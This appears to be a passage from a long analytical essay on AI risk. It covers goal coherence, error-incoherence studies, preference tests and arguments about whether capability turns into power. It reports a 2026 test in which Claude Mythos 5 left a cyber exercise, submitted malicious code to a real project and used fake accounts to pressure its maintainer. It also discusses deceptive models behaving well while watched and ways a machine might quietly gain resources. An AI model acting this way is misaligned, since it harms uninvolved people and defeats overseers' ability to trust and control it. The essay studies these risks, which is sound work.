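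The AI Impacts article argues that systems still face pressure to become coherent, because a system that notices its preferences conflict has a reason to fix them. Grace agrees that this pressure exists but doubts that it always makes a system more coherent. In one example, an entity prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but ranks apples above bananas and below pears. Grace suspects that such useless repairs are less common than useful ones, but admits to not knowing.

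One of Grace's scenarios for how AI might remain harmless has held up poorly. It assumes that people mostly want systems that turn inputs into outputs, as image generators do, and have little use for systems that pursue an outcome. By late 2026, OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The harder part of Grace's question remains, since an agent that works all day on a task may still have no goals beyond it.

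### Hard tasks and behavioral wanting

Yudkowsky's case for expecting goals depends less on theorems than on what difficult tasks require. In 2021 he debated this with Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI. Ngo asked about systems that would only propose plans, leaving people to decide whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this removed little of the danger, because most of it lies in the search for plans that work. A plan that reliably achieves something very hard has to deal with whatever might get in the way, including people. This holds whether the planner wants the result or is only answering a question about how to get it.

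Yudkowsky also compared the theory of expected utility to thermodynamics. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears, and he thought we could similarly know something about any mind that steers effectively without knowing how it works. Ngo asked for predictions the theory had made in advance, as thermodynamics had. His request was fair, since trained networks are messy and the theory describes ideal choosers. The point about plans depends on whether the most effective plans for hard tasks are usually dangerous, whether or not the comparison holds. People who check the plans can at least reject those they recognize as dangerous.

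Nate Soares made the connection between difficulty and goals more explicit in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He pointed out that the AI systems of the time were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and argued that these were more or less the same fact. If a machine keeps finding ways around the obstacles in a long project, an observer will naturally say that it wants the result, whatever is happening inside it.

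Soares uses "wanting" in a modest, behavioral sense, and his claim is hard to deny for long tasks. But it doesn't establish what the machine wants, or for how long. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that if "wanting" only means finding good, adaptable strategies for whatever the user asks for, then the user can change what the machine wants by changing the request. Such a machine would be very persistent within each task but would have no lasting goal across tasks. The paperclip maximizer has both kinds of persistence, and success at long tasks is evidence only of persistence within a task.

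### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If capable systems pursue stable goals that people didn't intend, their failures should have a pattern. The same system in the same situation should go wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They borrowed a standard method from statistics, which divides a model's error on a question into two parts:

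error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. They call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means all the errors are consistent, and 1 means none are. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

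The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions about their attitudes to matters such as being switched off. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they ran each question three times with each of 10 sets of worked examples, so that the variance would reflect changes in the prompt as well as chance.

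On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Even in this comparison, the inconsistency may come partly from the questions, because a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify any of them.

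As Qwen3 models got bigger, error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

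Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts lowered it further, because averaging *n* independent attempts divides the variance by *n* without changing the bias. But a machine acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because many actions are irreversible.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they describe an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that AI may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that people trained it for.

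### What error-incoherence measures

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets better in every way. Here are two models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The stronger model has one-eighth the total error of the weaker one, and its answers vary less. It scores as far more incoherent only because it makes almost no consistent mistakes.

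The software tasks are an extreme case of this. The researchers record whether the model's code passes each test in each run. If it passes a test in a share *p* of runs, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p × (1 − p). Dividing variance by error gives *p*, so for a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that improves from passing 6 runs in 30 to passing 24 therefore scores as four times as "incoherent". With many tests the relation is looser, because pass rates differ between tests, but we still can't tell from the measure alone whether a model has become more erratic.

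RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model whose bias and variance are both tiny, with the bias a thousandth of the variance. The model would have nearly the highest possible error-incoherence, but this would not show that it couldn't pursue goals against people's interests. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also thinks the "Hot Mess" paper's abstract emphasized results that suited its story, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size.

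A commenter on RobertM's post objected that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move with equal probability, so its choices look like noise. Others criticized the paper's theoretical argument that systems that optimize one fixed quantity are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of the same general type. RobertM quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and training produced them.

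Someone else defended the paper by arguing that a model with powerful general abilities and the wrong goal would know which action served that goal and take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. Highly variable failures are therefore some evidence that a model doesn't have both. RobertM answered that a deceptive model would behave well while people were measuring it, so its only visible errors would be real mistakes, and it would look incoherent but friendly. This limits what the experiments can show about deception. The defender's argument still has some force for models that aren't hiding anything, and the models in the study were probably too weak to hide much.

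One of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and said that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The author also mentioned other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied, including how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within one attempt fit together, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially in superintelligent systems.

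The missing kind of coherence, whether errors within one attempt fit together, matters most to the risk argument. A machine that adopted a different harmful goal every morning and pursued it competently until evening would have high variance between attempts, but its actions within each day would be coherent enough to cause harm.

### Answers to forced choices

Another study from the same period seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of described outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ², and looked for the values that best fitted the answers:

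probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μX − μY) ÷ √(σX² + σY²))

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If X's utility is higher by 1 and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose X about 84% of the time. The researchers found that more capable models' choices contained fewer cycles and fitted a single utility scale better. They concluded that language models develop value systems as they scale, including some that few people would endorse.

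Fewer cycles means fewer opportunities for a money pump, so the result is directly relevant to coherence. But because the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, the method can't easily distinguish indifference from Thornley's preferential gaps. If a model chooses the egg half the time and the album half the time, the method assigns both the same utility. Testing whether the model is indifferent would require adding a dollar to the egg and seeing whether its choices shift.

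Critics also doubt that such answers reflect anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the results of surveys of models' cultural values changed with the format of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, but averaging over formats can produce a consistent scale even from answers that depend heavily on wording. Even answers that form a perfect scale show only what a model chooses in a questionnaire.

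### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, a model's conduct did not match its answers in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In a cybersecurity exercise, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In one run the model went outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the 43 runs.

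The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long task, they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

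After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. It did not usually stop until the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment.

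Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which is equally likely if the maintainer is a human who uses such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in the service of finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm the cause.

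To find out how common the conduct was, the institute placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The zeros can't all be interpreted the same way. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often if it were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But the newer Claude models also suspected a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this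 suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Mythos 5 was plainly incoherent in one sense, because its actions and its judgments about harm did not fit a single set of values. Yet its conduct doesn't look like an industrial accident. In the replays with 16 additions it did the same thing every time, which Hägele and colleagues would call bias. In the original run it kept looking for ways around obstacles over a long and difficult task, which is behavioral wanting as Soares describes it. The failure comes closest to a case that Hägele and colleagues treat separately, in which a model coherently pursues a badly chosen goal that people trained it to pursue.

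The evidence for a lasting goal is weaker. An explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, which fits Christiano's idea of a machine whose wants depend on the request. A paperclip maximizer would not stop because of an instruction in its notes. The experiments also cover only cybersecurity exercises, where the assignment is to attack, so they can't show whether the same drive to finish the task would override a model's stated judgment in other work, such as accounting. Whether the attacker's goal would have outlasted the task made little difference to the maintainer.

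### Risk without coherence

Some people who worry about AI risk have stopped using the word "coherence" in response to the dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI*. A commenter on RobertM's post agreed that more capable things are often less coherent, meaning that their parts work together less efficiently than they could. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more capable. The commenter suggested calling this "relative coherence" and using "absolute coherence" for the ability to combine many things toward some end. Google now has much more absolute coherence than it did then.

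A less coherent system can still be more effective than a coherent one if it is capable enough. Before co-writing *The Hot Mess of AI*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effective capability is about equal to its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this rough measure, a small, well-run organization that applies 90% of its 100 units of capability to its aims would have 90 effective units, while a chaotic machine that applies 5% of its 10,000 units would have 500. If the machine's capability grows faster than its coherence falls, its effective capability keeps rising.

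The commenter's own case for risk needs only capability and values. Someone who lives next to an anthill is more capable than the whole colony. They don't need one overriding purpose, and may have many projects that don't fit together. Sooner or later they will want a patio or a vegetable bed, and the ants' views on how things should be "will not matter for long". With advanced AI, humanity is in the position of the ants. Hawking's engineer also floods an anthill, but for one particular project, whereas in the commenter's example many different passing interests could each be enough.

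This argument avoids the objections of Shah, Thornley and Grace because it doesn't depend on a theorem or a maximizer. It also doesn't depend on whether a system's errors vary from one attempt to the next. But it assumes that the machine has some preferences about the world beyond its current task. The commenter thinks minds normally have values, but the minds we know all evolved, and Bengio and colleagues hope to build a capable system without such preferences. The argument also assumes that the machine's preferences leave too little room for ours, though many people with gardens avoid disturbing birds' nests. Finally, it assumes that whoever is more capable gets to decide what happens.

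## Whether capability brings power over the world

Intelligence explains only part of a person's power over the ants in their garden. The person also has a shovel, legal title to the garden and a body millions of times heavier than an ant's. An AI system that surpassed people at every mental task would start without most of these other advantages, so the argument for AI risk has to include a reason to think that the system could acquire them or do without them.

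### Skill and resources

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Robin Hanson raised the same problem by asking how intelligence differs from wealth and power. A rich fool who wants a castle on a private island can get one, and the result is as improbable as if a genius had arranged it. One reader replied that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone with money can buy a phone that smart engineers designed. But the buyer still decides what to outsource. An heir who has never solved a hard problem can decide what a thousand engineers work on, and the engineers don't gain control by being smarter than the heir.

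One definition of power in political theory closely resembles Yudkowsky's measure. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), Brian Barry defined a person's power as the "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that person desires. What would otherwise have happened corresponds to Yudkowsky's base measure, and the desired direction to his preference ordering. Barry wanted to separate power from luck, since people who would get their way without acting have changed nothing. Neither Barry's definition nor a score in bits distinguishes power that comes from skill from power that comes from money or office.

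Yudkowsky gave Hanson a fuller answer the next day, in the post where he divided optimization power by resources used. He accepted that resources matter in a conflict. A better general can win with fewer troops, but even a suitcase nuclear bomb takes a few kilograms of matter, and when two equally intelligent opponents fight, the wealthier one usually wins. He put more weight on the range of situations an opponent can handle. A tiger will follow someone who runs and wait under the tree for someone who climbs, but it has no defense against poisoned meat. Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue easily by kicking the computer off the table, because the program could not foresee or resist anything outside the chessboard.

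Even if Deep Blue had foreseen that someone would kick it over, it could not have stopped them, because it needed a human operator even to move its chess pieces.

Hanson thought dividing results by "resources" was far too crude. He suggested using economists' production functions, which give the output for every combination of inputs, and asking how much the output changes when one input rises. Yudkowsky replied that economists can measure inputs and outputs because they have market prices, but an intelligent system may find a route to its goal that skips the priced steps.

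Even a toy production function helps to show what is at issue. Suppose that a rival has 1 unit of skill and 100 units of resources, and that a machine has 100 units of skill. Here is how they compare under two simple rules:

| Machine's resources | If output = skill × resources | If output = skill + resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machine 0, rival 100 | Machine 100, rival 101 |
| 1 | Machine 100, rival 100 | Machine 101, rival 101 |
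| 10 | Machine 1,000, rival 100 | Machine 110, rival 101 |

Under the adding rule, skill substitutes for resources, and the machine is almost the rival's equal before it owns anything. Breaking into computers may be a little like this. The multiplying rule seems closer to most of what people do, since a brilliant surgeon without an operating room saves few patients. Under this rule, a machine with nothing can do nothing, but it matches the rival with only a hundredth of the rival's resources and is far ahead with a tenth. People who plan to stay safe by keeping resources away from a very skilled machine have to keep nearly all of them away.

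### The case for withholding power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can do this. They consider "intelligence" too slippery for thinking about advanced AI and replace it with capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think it is what matters for AI's effects on society.

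Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power and describe the fear of AI in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they consider it irrelevant whether those capabilities are superhuman. People can still prevent either step. Those who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first, so they work on alignment, hoping that an arbitrarily powerful system will not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming that powerful.

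Their definition of power is looser than Barry's because it leaves out direction. It counts a volcano as powerful because a volcano changes its environment enormously, even though it doesn't steer anything. A system that only ranks job applicants barely changes its environment, but it can decide who works at a company. Barry's kind of power is the kind people would have to withhold, and it is harder to notice.

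Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from human history, and write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

The writer David Chapman uses the same history against the popular argument that humans dominate chimpanzees because they are smarter, so something smarter than humans would dominate humans. He replies that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution rather than better brains. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, similarly attributes humans' gain in power to culture as much as to biology. He adds that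 chimpanzees can't grasp human science at all, whereas people can at least describe any future intelligence in terms of physics and computation.

Chapman probably underestimates the power of early humans. With fire, spears and clothing they settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Still, humans with much the same kind of brain had modest power for most of their history and gained immense power only recently, so the brain alone can't explain the recent rise.

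Individual intelligence does explain some of the difference, however, since a chimpanzee that grew up on a university campus would not learn chemistry. A human brain seems to be necessary for a technological civilization but far from sufficient, and it is hard to say how much the brain contributes compared with everything else. Yudkowsky himself treated this as a question to investigate. In *New report* (2013), he asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from accumulated knowledge. He wanted to estimate the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself.

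### Borrowed knowledge and slow experiments

An obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that thinking produced technology and institutions in the first place. If human minds invented the steam engine and the limited company, better minds could presumably invent something more effective. This reply is convincing about where power ultimately comes from, but much less so about how quickly one very able newcomer could get it. Millions of people built civilization over many generations, and most of their ideas failed when somebody tried them.

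An AI system would not have to repeat all of that history. A language model starts with a large share of what people have written down. When a company improves its model, it can update every copy at once, whereas every child has to learn to read. This weakens the historical argument considerably, because early humans were held back by the slow accumulation of culture, and an AI system can build on what people have already accumulated.

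Another obstacle is that organizations rely on a great deal of unwritten knowledge, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI developers to have to acquire separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company. Gaining new knowledge is also slow when it requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, because societies limit how fast anyone can run them.

Even a technology that works can take decades to have its full effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electric power. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Owners who installed electric motors in their old factories gained very little. Productivity rose when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

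Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which describes a long causal chain between an increase in capability and its effects on society. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving itself. A system that doubled its skill overnight would still have to wait for clinical trial results or for a customer to sign a contract.

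This argument is strong for power that a system gains by permission, but weaker where no permission is needed. An attacker can break into a bank's computers without waiting for the bank to reorganize its offices. For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor point out instead that defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Google, for instance, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. Whether that is enough depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the software's owners install a repair, which is itself one of the slow human steps that the rest of their argument relies on.

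They also doubt that people would be facing an abler opponent. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than *people acting with the help of AI*, since people can add a machine's abilities to their own. They admit that chess is different, because a grandmaster with a chess program can hardly do better than play its moves. They attribute this to the machine's speed, and think that speed rarely matters so much elsewhere. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

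The comparison assumes that the AI is on its users' side. An army whose maps are secretly wrong would be better off without maps. If the concern is a machine with goals of its own, people can count its help as part of their strength only once they have reason to trust it, which alignment research is supposed to provide.

### Long plans and small advantages

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also expect AI to have no great advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that much of the error in both areas is irreducible, because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that the best people are already near the limit.

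Barak and Edelman similarly argue in *AI will change the world...* (2022) that very long plans are much less useful in the world than in chess. Looking many moves ahead is a great advantage in chess because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. In the world, too many things happen that no planner could have foreseen.

This limit could be severe. If any error in a forecaster's picture of the present doubles every month, a machine that starts with a picture 1,000 times as accurate as a human's can predict only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. With a picture a million times as accurate, it can predict about 20 months further ahead than the human.

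However, a machine that can change course doesn't have to see far ahead. The builders in Alex Flint's example put the wall back without predicting the vandal. A system that responded to each month's events a little better than its rivals could gain on them steadily without a long plan. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* criticizes people who conclude that AI will be weak because computing has diminishing returns. It argues that they ignore, among other things, the disproportionately large effect that a small advantage in intelligence can have.

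A betting game makes both sides of this dispute precise. Two players have 200 coins between them and bet one coin per round until one of them has everything. The table gives the machine's chance of ending up with all 200:

| Machine's starting coins | If it wins 50% of rounds | If it wins 51% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% |

A player who starts with as many coins as the opponent and wins 51 rounds in 100 is almost certain to win the game, which supports Gwern's argument. But a new AI system would more likely start with 10 coins than with 100, and with the same edge it would then lose two times out of three. The other player in the game also has to keep betting. People who saw a machine winning could refuse to play, change the rules or switch it off, so the machine would do best if nobody realized that a contest was under way.

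Persuasion matters more than most abilities here, because a machine without a body could act in the physical world by persuading people to help it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the existing evidence that language models are dangerously persuasive. In one evaluation, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the model, and others could lose at most a £20 bonus by giving it to charity. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a model could persuade a technician to commit sabotage.

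Even if their prediction is correct, this route to power could remain open. Employers pay people, so they rarely need to persuade them to act against their own interests. A system that could earn money by writing software could hire people for ordinary-looking jobs, and each person could reasonably believe their job was harmless.

### Power in numbers

Holden Karnofsky thinks the debate over how far intelligence can go is partly irrelevant. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he considers AI systems with roughly human skills that seek to disempower humanity. If there were about as many of them as people, or more, he writes, "we've got a civilization-level problem". Their numbers could make them dangerous without superhuman insight, because companies can copy software, unlike skilled workers.

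The hardware used to train a model could also run a great many copies of it. By a common rule of thumb, learning from a word takes a language model about three times as much computation as writing one. Hardware that trained a model on 30 trillion words could therefore generate about 90 trillion words in the same time. If doing one person's job for a year took 10 million words of reasoning, that would be 9 million years of work. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the later stages of training and the computation needed to reread earlier text. But even if the total were a hundred times too high, the company that trained the first such model could immediately run a workforce the size of a large city's. Some of the copies could then look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

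Karnofsky's argument avoids several of the objections to superintelligence. It does not depend on a single scale of ability or on how much an extra unit of intelligence helps. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people with AI tools is also a weaker objection to it, because one person can supervise only a limited number of AI copies.

Large numbers, however, have often brought very little power. In the early twentieth century, little more than a thousand senior civil servants, backed by an army, governed about 300 million people in India for the British. The officials could act together in a way that the population mostly could not. Copies of one model might be able to act together more easily than 300 million strangers, since they would have the same training and could exchange messages very quickly. But they would also need a shared goal that lasted longer than a single task, and the evidence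 that current models have such goals is weak.

Another weakness of the copies, which no human population has had, would be that somebody owns the computers they run on and can cut the power. That is a real safeguard while the copies are only a convenience, but using it would be disruptive once they run the payroll, the warehouses and the power company.

### How people hand power over

Companies and governments could give a system power a little at a time because the system is useful, so it may not have to seize any. Narayanan and Kapoor have to explain why this would stop before the system had a dangerous amount.

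"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument mostly on how organizations adopt technology. In its example, someone sends a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Organizations give a system larger tasks only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones. Self-driving cars went through more than two decades of this testing, and the companies with poor safety practices mostly did badly. Cruise lost its license and fell behind Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

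Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from other kinds of engineering, such as circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit, regular audits, and the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would soon approve actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win by skipping the reviews. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them, much as factory workers came to monitor machines.

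Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that AI systems can gain power without first proving reliable or safe. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who has yet to notice the infection. Hospitals had given the tool a role in life-and-death decisions before it had been shown to work. The other example is the recommendation algorithms of social media companies, which gained great influence over what people read and watch. Regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transportation, where a crash is obvious, and others to resemble social media.

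A system that behaved well in small matters in order to be trusted with larger ones would also pass. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their view that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, and its argument is stronger here. If telling a trustworthy system from a deceptive one requires methods that nobody has yet, then so does deciding which systems can safely be given power, so the first link in the chain is no easier to break than the second.

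*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* questions the comparison with factories. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains. Narayanan describes a future in which AI makes most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook makes now, and the reply asks what work would then be left for human brains. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is oversight. But a supervisor who no longer makes the decisions may gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge them, and power would then have passed to the AI even though the supervisor was still formally in charge.

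Evidence from 2026 shows people handing over work quite readily when mistakes do little harm. OpenAI's researchers, for example, gave agents long tasks that the agents usually failed to complete without help. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a failed coding task mostly wastes computing time, and nobody had to trust the agents with work that people couldn't check. The evidence doesn't show what a company would do if the agents succeeded 99% of the time and checking them had become the main expense.

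The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 that July bears more directly on the argument for AI risk. The model tried to turn skill into influence over a person when it used fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. It had more freedom in the test than the principle of least privilege would allow.

The attempt did no real harm, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a machine can easily repeat such attempts. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 would succeed. In practice the attempts are not independent, since people who discover one set of fake accounts become more suspicious of the next. But they have to discover the first set, and even a successful attempt would bring control over one project, which is much less than control over a country.

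Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claims in two ways. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but say they do not know what would come after it, which is largely what the risk argument is about. They also leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need separate analysis. An army that puts an AI system in charge of weapons has itself given the system resources, and the army's fear of a rival is a reason not to spend two decades on testing.
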